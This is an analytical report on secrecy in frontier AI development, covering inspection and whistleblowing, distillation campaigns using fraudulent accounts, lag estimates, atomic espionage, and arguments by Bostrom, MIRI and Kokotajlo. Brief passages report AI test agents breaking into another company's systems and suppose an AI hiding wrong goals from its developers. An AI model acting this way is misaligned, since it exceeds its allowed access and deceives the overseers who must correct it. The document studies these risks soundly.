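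Inspectors could interview several members of a team separately about what they had worked on that month, then compare their answers with each other and with the computer logs. People telling a false story would have to agree on many details, some of which they may not have thought of. But people who know that an interview is coming can prepare for it, and honest people forget things or contradict one another, so inconsistencies are a reason to investigate further but seldom prove anything. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. An authoritarian state, for example, could use them to find out what its citizens really think.

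A whistleblower can tell inspectors about things they didn't know to ask about. After the Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered it only after a family quarrel led Saddam's son-in-law to defect. A whistleblower programme is meant to make such disclosures less dependent on luck by giving staff a safe way to report violations and a reason to do so.

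Whistleblowing can also expose secrets, because an employee who reports a forbidden training run may reveal how it works. Baker and colleagues therefore have in mind narrow programmes that don't make reports public. An employee might, for example, tell inspectors only which building or project to examine, and the inspectors could then use the more discreet technical checks. Reporting is also much more dangerous in some countries than in others. An American engineer might lose a job and face a lawsuit, while a Chinese engineer who helped foreign inspectors might go to prison. If an agreement relied mainly on whistleblowers, the more open country would probably face closer scrutiny than its rival and would have good reason to object.

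Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well either method would work, because that depends on how many people are involved in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. A secret training run on 5,000 chips needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might talk, while a secret research project might need only five people who chose one another. Staff reports are therefore likely to be least reliable for small research projects, which are also the hardest for sensors to detect.

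## How long a secret lasts, and whether secrecy delays everyone

A research secret can end without a leak, because someone outside the project can think of the same method. How soon this happens determines what a company gains from secrecy. It also affects whether secrecy slows the whole field, since hiding a method can't delay rivals for long if they all have it within a few months.

### Five ways a secret ends

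Sometimes a secret ends because its owner publishes it. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers. Even a partial disclosure can help a rival. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that leaked test results can steer competitors toward research they wouldn't have thought promising, and that a leak becomes more likely with every organisation that has the information.

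Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. California courts generally won't enforce a contract that forbids someone to join a competitor, and in mid-2025 Meta hired about ten researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. A researcher who leaves every document behind still remembers which experiments failed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what atomic spying might teach about AI, discusses this kind of tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down. It includes "taste", a feel for which problems are worth attempting. Taste is hard for spies to steal, so hiring is probably the best way to get it. It is hard to measure how much knowledge moves this way, because the old employer doesn't know what its former staff are using and the new one has no reason to say.

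Attempts to stop people leaving with knowledge can also backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the boldest claims about theft. After interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers, the Harrises conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Most of their sources are anonymous, so nobody else can check these claims, and the Harrises are arguing for much tighter government security. None of the public incidents they list involved the theft of a leading model's weights.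 In those incidents, Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese companies, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted data.

Copying from a product's outputs is much better documented, because it leaves traces on the victim's own computers. A developer can put millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between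 May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

If the answers in those exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about 150 billion tokens. INTELLECT-1, a small model by current standards, trained on about a trillion. So copying at this scale probably refines a model the copier has already trained and doesn't replace the first stage of training.

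Copying can begin almost as soon as a product appears. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, repeats a claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of its release, but warns that Anthropic's counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified. The American government supports the general charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of copying and claims that this significantly shortened their development, but gives no figure. It also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

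Anthropic can't say exactly how much the copying helped. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The gains may be uneven across tasks. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a lot of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Kimi K3 launched in July and topped a well-known coding leaderboard within hours, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far below the newest American models on cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That is plausible, since a copier learns only from the questions it asks, but a model can be weak at a task for many other reasons.

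Finally, rivals work out how to do things themselves, and they do it faster once they know something is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, in January 2025 and published the method, so the secret lasted about four months. DeepSeek may have had help, since the American agencies allege that it was already copying reasoning from American models.

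Observers also have difficulty telling original work from copying in more recent Chinese models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that some people see Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and adds that test scores can't separate these from the gains due to copying.

### How much time better security buys

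A method stops being exclusive as soon as any one of these things happens. If each happens at a steady rate, then on average

time exclusive = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …)

where each T is the average time that one way of losing the secret would take if it were the only one.

Suppose rivals would take 12 months on average to rediscover a company's method, and also 12 months on average to steal it. The method stays exclusive for 1 / (1/12 + 1/12), or 6 months. If the company doubles the average time to theft to 24 months, the method stays exclusive for only 8 months. Perfect protection against theft would extend that to 12 months, because securing the company's computers doesn't stop rivals from having the same idea.

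These are averages, and individual secrets vary a great deal. If secrets last 6 months on average, a method has about a 14% chance of staying exclusive for a year, and that rises to 22% if the average is 8 months.

Security matters less when there are more rivals. If three companies are each looking for the method and each would take 12 months on average, one of them will find it after 4 months on average. If theft would also take 12 months on average, the method stays exclusive for an average of 3 months. Doubling the time to theft adds less than two weeks.

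Security is worth more for a secret that others are unlikely to rediscover. If rediscovery would take five years on average and theft one, the method stays exclusive for an average of 10 months, and doubling the time to theft raises this to about 17. A company should therefore spend most on protecting its least obvious discoveries. It may have trouble identifying them, because its researchers will find an idea obvious once they have had it.

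The formula treats the ways of losing a secret as independent, but one often speeds up another. For example, a rival that hires one engineer or hears that a certain experiment worked may rediscover the rest in weeks.

### How far behind the followers are

Test scores give some idea of how quickly rivals catch up. Most measurements compare closed models, which companies sell access to, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many capability tests, and its *Open-weight models* lists separate results for particular skills. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, focuses on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, according to The Decoder's *China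 is falling behind in the AI race*.

| Measurement | Models tested | Skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including mathematics and software | 8 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly, from photographs | 7 |
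| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the followers seem to be catching up. CAISI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is growing, while an independent index shows it holding fairly steady. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap on its general index at 3 months. Reading from a chart of the same index, SCSP put the American lead over China at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. One executive told NDTV in July that the gap was collapsing exponentially and would soon disappear, but Epoch's cyber result three months later doesn't support that claim.

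The measured lag also depends on the test. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly equal to the American models of early 2026, but CAISI, using private tests, found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Developers can prepare for tests whose questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to how far behind a developer is.

The gaps are also backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of this kind, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models would take to reach that score.

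The most important limitation is that testers can compare only the models that companies release, and internal deployment may begin months earlier. So

lead = gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If the leader used a model for six months before releasing it, and a follower released a matching model four months later after holding it for one month, the leader was nine months ahead, although the published gap was four. If the follower held its model for longer than the leader did, the true lead was shorter than the published gap. If insiders are right that OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger systems than they sell, the lead is longer, but an anonymous remark doesn't give outsiders enough evidence to add a specific number of months to the table.

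A four-month gap also doesn't mean that secrets last four months. A company that knows every method may still trail because it has too few chips, and a company that copies a product's answers may match the product without learning how its maker built it.

The gaps cast some doubt on the worst claims about theft. Harris and Harris write that until the laboratories are secure, the United States has no lead to lose. If China were regularly stealing the newest weights and handing them to its companies, those companies' products would probably not trail by four to eight months. But a government might keep stolen weights for its own use, or lack the chips to run them for many customers. The gaps are therefore evidence against theft helping Chinese companies on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about whether theft happens.

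### What atomic spies saved the Soviet Union

Historians have argued for decades over how much time a state can save by stealing a secret, and their main case is the Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

Spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately provided the bomb's design, which helped persuade Soviet scientists that it wasn't American disinformation. This was important because the Soviet project's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the test failed.

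David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language history of the Soviet programme, thinks the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved two to three years. Soviet physicists were already good enough to use what the spies sent, and could have managed without it a little later. Holloway adds that the intelligence would have helped more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

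Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to do a lot of work to check and adapt everything they received. He accepts that the stolen material removed a good deal of uncertainty.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans toward Holloway's estimate because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, but treats it as an informed guess because he didn't calculate it from a model. If Holloway is right, theft ended the American monopoly after four years, when independent discovery would have ended it after six or seven.

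Publication also helped the Soviet Union. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped that an approved account would prevent worse leaks by making clear what people could discuss. He thought the technical details were the real secret, while his critics thought the general outline would save a rival the most time. Gordin considers the critics more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems and a textbook for new staff, and spies filled in some of what it left out.

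The theft also weakened American and British efforts to control materials. The two countries had tried to buy up the world's supply of good uranium ore, which left the Soviet Union with ore too poor to make a uranium bomb quickly. But the poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies had provided a design for a plutonium bomb. A country that restricts a rival's supply of AI chips could have the same problem if the rival steals methods that need fewer chips.

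Even if Gordin is right, removing the uncertainty may have mattered, because a state that is sure it will soon have a weapon can take risks it wouldn't take if it were only guessing. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his own bomb would deter them.

The Manhattan Project's security officers hid it more successfully from the American public and most of Congress than from Stalin. Groves particularly feared questions from Congress about the budget. Fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees were Soviet spies, but several of those spies held important positions. Two agencies that disliked each other shared responsibility for catching them.

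The most important atomic spies acted mainly out of political conviction. Klaus Fuchs had been a communist activist in Germany, and Ted Hall, who volunteered to spy at 19, thought the Soviet Union should not have to face an American monopoly on the bomb. No country today appeals to scientists all over the world in that way. But AI companies don't vet their staff the way a weapons programme does, and an employee who sells commercial secrets usually risks a lighter punishment than an atomic spy did. Money and patriotism may therefore be more common motives now.

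### Theft in simulation games

In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies, all trying to develop extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. When a team researched in secret, its success often depended on whether it could hack others or keep them out. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and some signed agreements to slow down while continuing to develop AI in private.

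This is weak evidence about how often real secrets leak. The rules give each team a score for cyber power and let it take secret actions, so the designers made theft an obvious move. A player who steals weights risks only losing a game, whereas Fuchs went to prison. The facilitators drew the findings from memory, grouping their impressions into themes, and didn't count thefts. At most, the games show that people who think about such a race for a few hours soon consider stealing, and that plans that assume nobody will steal are naive.

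### Does secrecy slow the whole field?

Some people who want AI research to slow down would welcome it going underground. They argue that each breakthrough depends on earlier ones, so a small group that can't read other people's results has to make every breakthrough itself. Many isolated groups would then progress more slowly than one open community with the same total number of researchers.

A simple model shows that the logic is sound. Two equal teams must complete three steps in order, and each step would take a team working alone an average of 12 months. A team's chance of completing a step is the same every month, however long it has been trying.

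If the teams share every result, both move on as soon as one of them solves a step. That takes 6 months on average, so they finish all three steps in 18. If they work in secret, each has to solve every step itself. The first to finish takes about 25 months on average, because when one team solves a step early, the other can't use the result to start the next step sooner.

In this example, secrecy delays the first success by about seven months. It delays the slower team much more, to an average of about 47 months, compared with 18 if the teams share their work. The winner therefore gets an average lead of over 22 months.

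The delay depends on the number of steps and teams. In each row below, one team would take 36 months to complete all the steps.

| Teams | Steps | Months to first success, sharing | Months to first success, in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 16 |

If only one big idea is missing, secrecy doesn't delay the first success, because there are no earlier results to share. Secrecy causes more delay when progress consists of many small steps, and when hiding work splits a large community into several groups. The case for driving research underground is therefore strongest for a field like present-day AI, where thousands of people build on one another's work.

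But secrets leak, and leaks reduce the delay. Suppose that whichever team is behind can also steal the next result, and that stealing it takes 12 months on average. The first success then comes after about 22 months instead of 25. If theft takes only 3 months, the first success comes after 20, two months later than with full sharing. Secrecy that lasts only a few months may greatly increase mistrust between rivals while hardly slowing them down.

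Compulsory sharing would also weaken the incentive to race, as the *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues. In the example with two teams and three steps, sharing would be slower than secrecy only if it reduced the pace of research by more than about 27%. Companies could plausibly cut their research budgets by that much if they could no longer profit from their discoveries. A ban on secrecy might therefore slow AI more than secrecy does, though governments could replace the lost investment with public money.

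The early history of nuclear physics offers some evidence. In 1940 physicists in New York found that pure graphite would work in a reactor and kept the result secret. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, got a discouraging result from graphite that wasn't pure enough, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because other Germans realised that purer graphite might work but considered it too expensive.

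In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. Withholding the results may have delayed one rival's research while alerting another to its importance.

### When chips and AI systems set the pace

A lack of ideas is only one of the things that can delay a developer. Suppose that two of the three steps are building larger data centres, and that each takes any team exactly 12 months, whatever it knows. The remaining step is a discovery that would take one team an average of 12 months. The first team then finishes after an average of 30 months, 24 of building and 6 of research, whether or not the teams share their work. Secrecy no longer delays the first success, because knowing a rival's methods doesn't speed up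 construction.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly concludes that if developers can get to very powerful AI just by making today's kind of network larger, there may be no AI equivalent of the plutonium bomb design to steal. Spies would still be useful for learning the many small engineering details that make a large system work.

Chips can also limit how many experiments a company runs, which has the opposite effect and makes secrecy slow the field more. Two secretive companies will waste some of their compute repeating each other's experiments, including many that fail. If they shared their results, each could skip what the other had already tried. Whether secrecy delays everyone depends more on whether developers need compute mainly for bigger training runs or for testing ideas than on whether compute drives progress.

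AI systems that do research would shorten the delay. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research. If AI made every team in the example ten times as fast, sharing teams would finish in 1.8 months and the first of two secretive teams in about 2.5. Secrecy would still make the first success take over a third longer, but the delay would be only about three weeks.

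If the leader were the only one with such a system, it would lose little by working alone. The three steps would take it about 3.6 months, and sharing results with its slower rival would save about ten days. The leader could run thousands of copies of its AI researcher and have them read one another's results, which would give it a large internal research community. The argument for driving research underground depends on an isolated group being short of colleagues, which the leader would not be.

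A secret would also be worth much more. Keeping a method exclusive for six months gives an ordinary developer a six-month lead, but a developer doing research at ten times the normal speed could make five years of ordinary progress in that time, provided it had the chips. Its rivals couldn't copy from the answers of a system it never sold, and they would fall further behind every month if they had to rediscover its methods at the old speed. They would gain most by stealing the weights of the AI that does the research, because a thief with enough chips to run it would get some of the leader's speed as well as its knowledge.

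## Whether secrecy helps careful developers

A developer that gets far ahead in secret can use its lead to work on safety or to get further ahead. Supporters of secrecy argue that a careful developer needs a lead, because it can't stop to test its system if a rival will overtake it. But secrecy gives the same lead to a careless developer and hides that developer's work from the people who might object.

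### What a careful developer can do with a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what would happen if AI developers shared more of their work. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences.

His main worry is that sharing removes the option of pausing. Some safety measures may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can design them in advance. Suppose they take six months to design, build and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer that is nine months ahead can add them and still be first. But if everyone has the same algorithms, a developer can get ahead only through better chips or data, and the leader might be just two months ahead. If it stops for six months, it loses the lead to someone who may be less careful.

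Safety can also make a system worse at its job. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could tolerate the slower speed while it looked for a better method or persuaded others to accept limits.

Openness also lets more developers reach the frontier, and one reckless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of waiting until its system is safe, there is a 73% chance that three rivals all wait, but only a 12% chance that 20 do. Likewise, the more groups that have a dangerous method, the more likely it is that one will misuse it or have an accident.

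These arguments concern science and source code. Bostrom judges other kinds of openness differently.

| What developers share | Reason to share it | Reason to hide it | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and known risks | Others can use the methods and find faults in them | They may reveal other technical details | Good, if little else leaks |
| Goals, plans and governance | Rivals who expect to benefit from the leader's success have less reason to rush | None given | Generally welcome |
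| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Science and source code | Methods spread faster, and researchers duplicate less work | The leader may be unable to pause | Good early on, but risky near the end |

Methods that developers publish many years before the final stage of a race would probably have spread by then anyway, so early publication does little harm. A developer could therefore publish its work at first and stop later. Bostrom sees a problem with this, because one purpose of openness is to assure others that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI. They have little reason to believe that promise if the developer can stop sharing when it matters most. AI companies have become less open as their systems have improved, though they also had commercial reasons for this.

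Bostrom thinks outsiders may be more useful for safety than for capability. A developer soon finds out if its system can't do a task, but it can deceive itself about safety for much longer. Outsiders are less likely to share its optimism. But if a group is exceptionally careful, opening up could bring in people who care less about safety than its own staff do.

Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative. His argument about pausing shows that secrecy can give a leading developer time for safety work, but not that the developer would use the time that way.

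### MIRI's decision to stop publishing by default

MIRI, the research group behind the strictest of the draft treaties, chose secrecy for its own work. In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected their release to have a specific safety benefit.

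MIRI was trying to clarify basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. Soares thought such work might turn out to be useful only for safety, like interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds to keep track of errors but doesn't make computers any faster. But the work might also resemble probability theory. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it when they invented systems that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it had, so it preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

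Secrecy also seemed to help the researchers think. Some had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered, because they expected to make their results public. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from half-finished ideas. He compared them to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

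He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get scientific feedback and raise money, and it would lose chances to work with outsiders who shared its concerns. The longer it kept a result private, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

The evidence that secrecy helped MIRI comes mostly from its own researchers' accounts of how they felt, and secrecy made it difficult for anyone else to judge the work. By 2024 MIRI was turning to policy and outreach, which it had mostly left to others in 2018. Rapid progress in AI would have been reason enough for that change, so it doesn't show that secrecy had failed.

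MIRI also differs from frontier AI companies in being a non-profit with no product to launch. It kept ideas private partly so that those companies wouldn't use them, whereas a company that hides its research can still use it to build a more powerful system.

### Too few people to check the work

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

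Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down by the government. He thought only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

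This is more worrying because some faults are hard to notice. When a rocket explodes, its engineers look for the cause and try again. But an AI with the wrong goals might try to hide them from its developers, and if it were more capable than they were, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result of a secret project is an AI that its developers wrongly believe they can trust.

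If the AI did work as its developers wanted, they would have enormous power over everyone else. They might misuse it even if they had started with good intentions. For example, leaders who feared prosecution for risks they had taken earlier might ask the AI how to avoid a trial. Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the president about the project, because a president who was part of the secret would be more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. The rest of the government and the public might find out too late to act.

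He gives several reasons for changing his mind:

- He had thought that announcing progress would make rivals speed up, but now thinks they will go almost as fast as they can whatever the leader says.
- He expects China's government to find out about a secret American project even if the American public doesn't.
- He had hoped that well-intentioned people would build AGI first, but now thinks they too would be tempted to abuse their power.
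- He had treated openness as a single choice, when a company can disclose what its systems do and how it makes decisions without releasing the weights.

His claim that rivals are already racing is the most doubtful. Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. If it isn't, an American announcement could persuade it to start, much as Sputnik spurred on the United States. The Soviet theft of atomic secrets supports his claim about China's government, but there is less evidence about how much China knows about American AI research today.

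A reader of the essay objected that openness wouldn't spread power, because whoever chose the goals of a superintelligent system would hold that power. If the project became known, the government would probably take it over, and the president would have the power instead of the company. This is a serious objection to relying on openness alone. But courts and legislatures can limit a project more easily while they still have more power than its leaders, and only if they know about it.

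### When AI systems do the research

Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people know about them. If each person has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in any month, a secret known to 1,000 people has about a 0.2% chance of lasting six months, compared with 84% for one known to only 30.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025) suggests that automated research could make such small groups sufficient. A few senior researchers might direct thousands of AI systems, which can't leave the company or contact a journalist unless someone gives them the means. The paper describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible, and presents its argument as speculation.

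A company might want secrecy for most of the reasons Kokotajlo gives. It might also want to avoid nationalisation, or to keep spies from learning how valuable its system was. And it would have less reason to sell its best system, because it could use that system to develop a better one.

A company developing AI in secret would still have to pay for computing. The essay's rough central estimate is $10 billion to $100 billion, but its full range is $70 million to $2 trillion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, when it had a very popular public product. A company in the middle of a secret intelligence explosion could keep selling older models to pay its bills.

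Satellite photographs might not reveal a secret intelligence explosion, since most of the data centres would already exist and would look the same whether they served customers or ran AI researchers. An outside analyst might work out that a company had far more chips than its customers needed, but would have to know how much computing its public models used. A foreign intelligence service might also discover the secret. Outsiders might too, if the company still needed to train its best system on conversations with customers. The essay accepts that these last two possibilities make a secret intelligence explosion less likely.

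An employee could raise the alarm, but the public might take it for the usual exaggeration about AI. Commenters on the essay thought a whistleblower would need evidence, such as internal papers or records of the system doing research by itself.

One of them also doubted there would be a sudden jump, and expected steadier progress and strong competition from cheaper models. The author replied that steady progress inside a company could still look sudden from outside. For example, if a company released a model every four months but sped up its research tenfold, each release would contain more than three years of ordinary progress.

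The AI systems might be able to expose the project themselves. Kokotajlo says a small group would have to decide, among other things, whether a system should always obey the company or should alert the government or the public if its developers appear to have become corrupt. A company that cared most about secrecy would presumably train its systems to stay silent.

### Does the careful developer keep its secret longest?

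Secrecy makes AI development safer only if the developers that keep secrets well are careful often enough. Suppose five developers each have a secret that gives them a lead, and only one of them is careful. If the careful developer is no better or worse at keeping secrets than the others, a careless developer will keep its secret longest four times out of five.

Now suppose that each secret leaks at a steady rate, and that the careful developer's leaks c times as fast as each of the others. The chance that it lasts longest is

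24 / ((c + 1) × (c + 2) × (c + 3) × (c + 4))

| Careful developer's leak rate, compared with the others | Chance that its secret lasts longest |
|---|---|
| Half as fast | 41% |
| The same | 20% |
| One and a half times as fast | 11% |
| Twice as fast | 7% |

Being careful could help a developer keep its secrets longer. A developer that fears disaster has a strong reason to protect its weights, and may turn away customers or investors who want too much access. Its staff may be more loyal if they trust its leaders. Good management could also make a company better at safety and security.

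But careful developers may tell more people, such as outside testers and regulators. If a project known to 30 people brings in 100 outsiders who are as likely to talk as the staff, the chance of keeping it secret for six months falls from 84% to 46%. Careful developers may also be less likely to have a lead, because they have spent time on safety that others spent on capability.

A careful company can reduce this disadvantage by controlling what outsiders learn. People who test a system for dangerous abilities needn't know how the company trained it. Testing may then expose what the system can do without exposing the methods that give the company its lead.

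To compare secrecy with openness, suppose that secrecy gives the leader enough time for thorough safety work and that openness doesn't. Let

- a = the chance that a leader working in secret is careful
- d = the share of the risk of disaster that a careful leader would remove by using its lead
- q = the share of the risk that outside scrutiny would remove if developers were open

If the risk is otherwise the same, openness is safer when

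q > a × d

Suppose a careful leader could remove 80% of the risk. If there is a one in five chance that the leader is careful, outsiders must remove more than 16% of the risk for openness to be safer. If the chance is one in two, they must remove more than 40%. If the chance is only 7%, because careful developers leak more, removing a little under 6% is enough.

The comparison leaves out the abuse of power, which is another reason for openness. It also assumes that a company must choose between complete secrecy and complete openness, but confidential inspections could allow some scrutiny without revealing the company's methods to rivals.

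The value of d may be much lower than 80%. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that making a superintelligent system safe would probably take more than a year. Developers might have to stop several times and repeat training runs, and some faults might not appear in tests. But he told Lawfare in August 2026 that American companies were only about six months ahead of Chinese ones. A careful company with that lead could fix some problems but would run out of time for the hardest ones. Secrecy would help much more if it extended the lead to several years.

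### What companies have done

Nobody can put reliable numbers on how many developers are careful or how they would use a lead, but their conduct offers some evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable systems. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

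This supports Bostrom's argument that close competition can make even a developer worried about safety unwilling to stop. It also gives Anthropic a safety reason to protect its lead. But Anthropic has to judge how far ahead it is of companies that may be hiding their best systems, and outsiders have no good way to check that judgement. The change doesn't show that Anthropic would pause if it had a long lead.

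In an earlier case, Anthropic changed a security requirement in its rules shortly before releasing a model, and outsiders couldn't tell whether this was a sensible correction or a way to avoid delaying the release. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt asked what had prompted the change, how many employees the new requirement covered and why Anthropic believed it had always complied. He raised the possibility that a late assessment might have found the company's security inadequate.

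Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three weeks later, Kokotajlo complained to Lawfare that OpenAI was releasing only a few details at a time. According to Fortune, OpenAI and two independent groups published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI also delayed reporting a breach involving Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people. Google confirmed a May breach only in September, after a press report.

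A company may need several weeks to find out what happened, and publishing too soon could help another attacker. But a delay also protects the company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives. These cases don't show how often companies hide incidents, because nobody can count the ones that never became public. They are still reason enough not to assume that a company keeps secrets only for safety.

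Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit permanent outside evaluators. This counts in the companies' favour, because the evaluators could see things the companies would prefer to hide. How much the pledges count will depend on how many evaluators the companies admit and whether the evaluators can publish what they find.

Cotra's post in Planned Obsolescence illustrates how limited such access has been. She works at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. In METR's first exercise inside an AI company, only one employee had access, and for three weeks that person had to avoid giving anything away, even in meetings with their own manager.

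### Guarding the weights and opening the rest

Kokotajlo wants companies to guard their weights but be open about most other things, and *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* suggests several ways of doing this. Once a company's AI reached certain scores on capability tests, the company would have to publish the best results of its internal systems. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. The company would also publish its argument that the systems were safe, and let employees criticise that argument without asking permission.

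Kokotajlo thinks these measures could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's safety argument and studying its models. He accepts that they would help some hostile groups learn things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the danger. In his view, China's government will probably know most of the information already, and a safety argument would do little to help a rival build a better system.

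Giving 10,000 outside researchers access to unreleased models would be riskier than publishing a safety argument. Chinese companies have allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models already on sale, and outsiders with this access could try to copy models before their release. Monitoring would help, but the company would have to distinguish researchers who ask many questions to find faults from those collecting answers to train another model.

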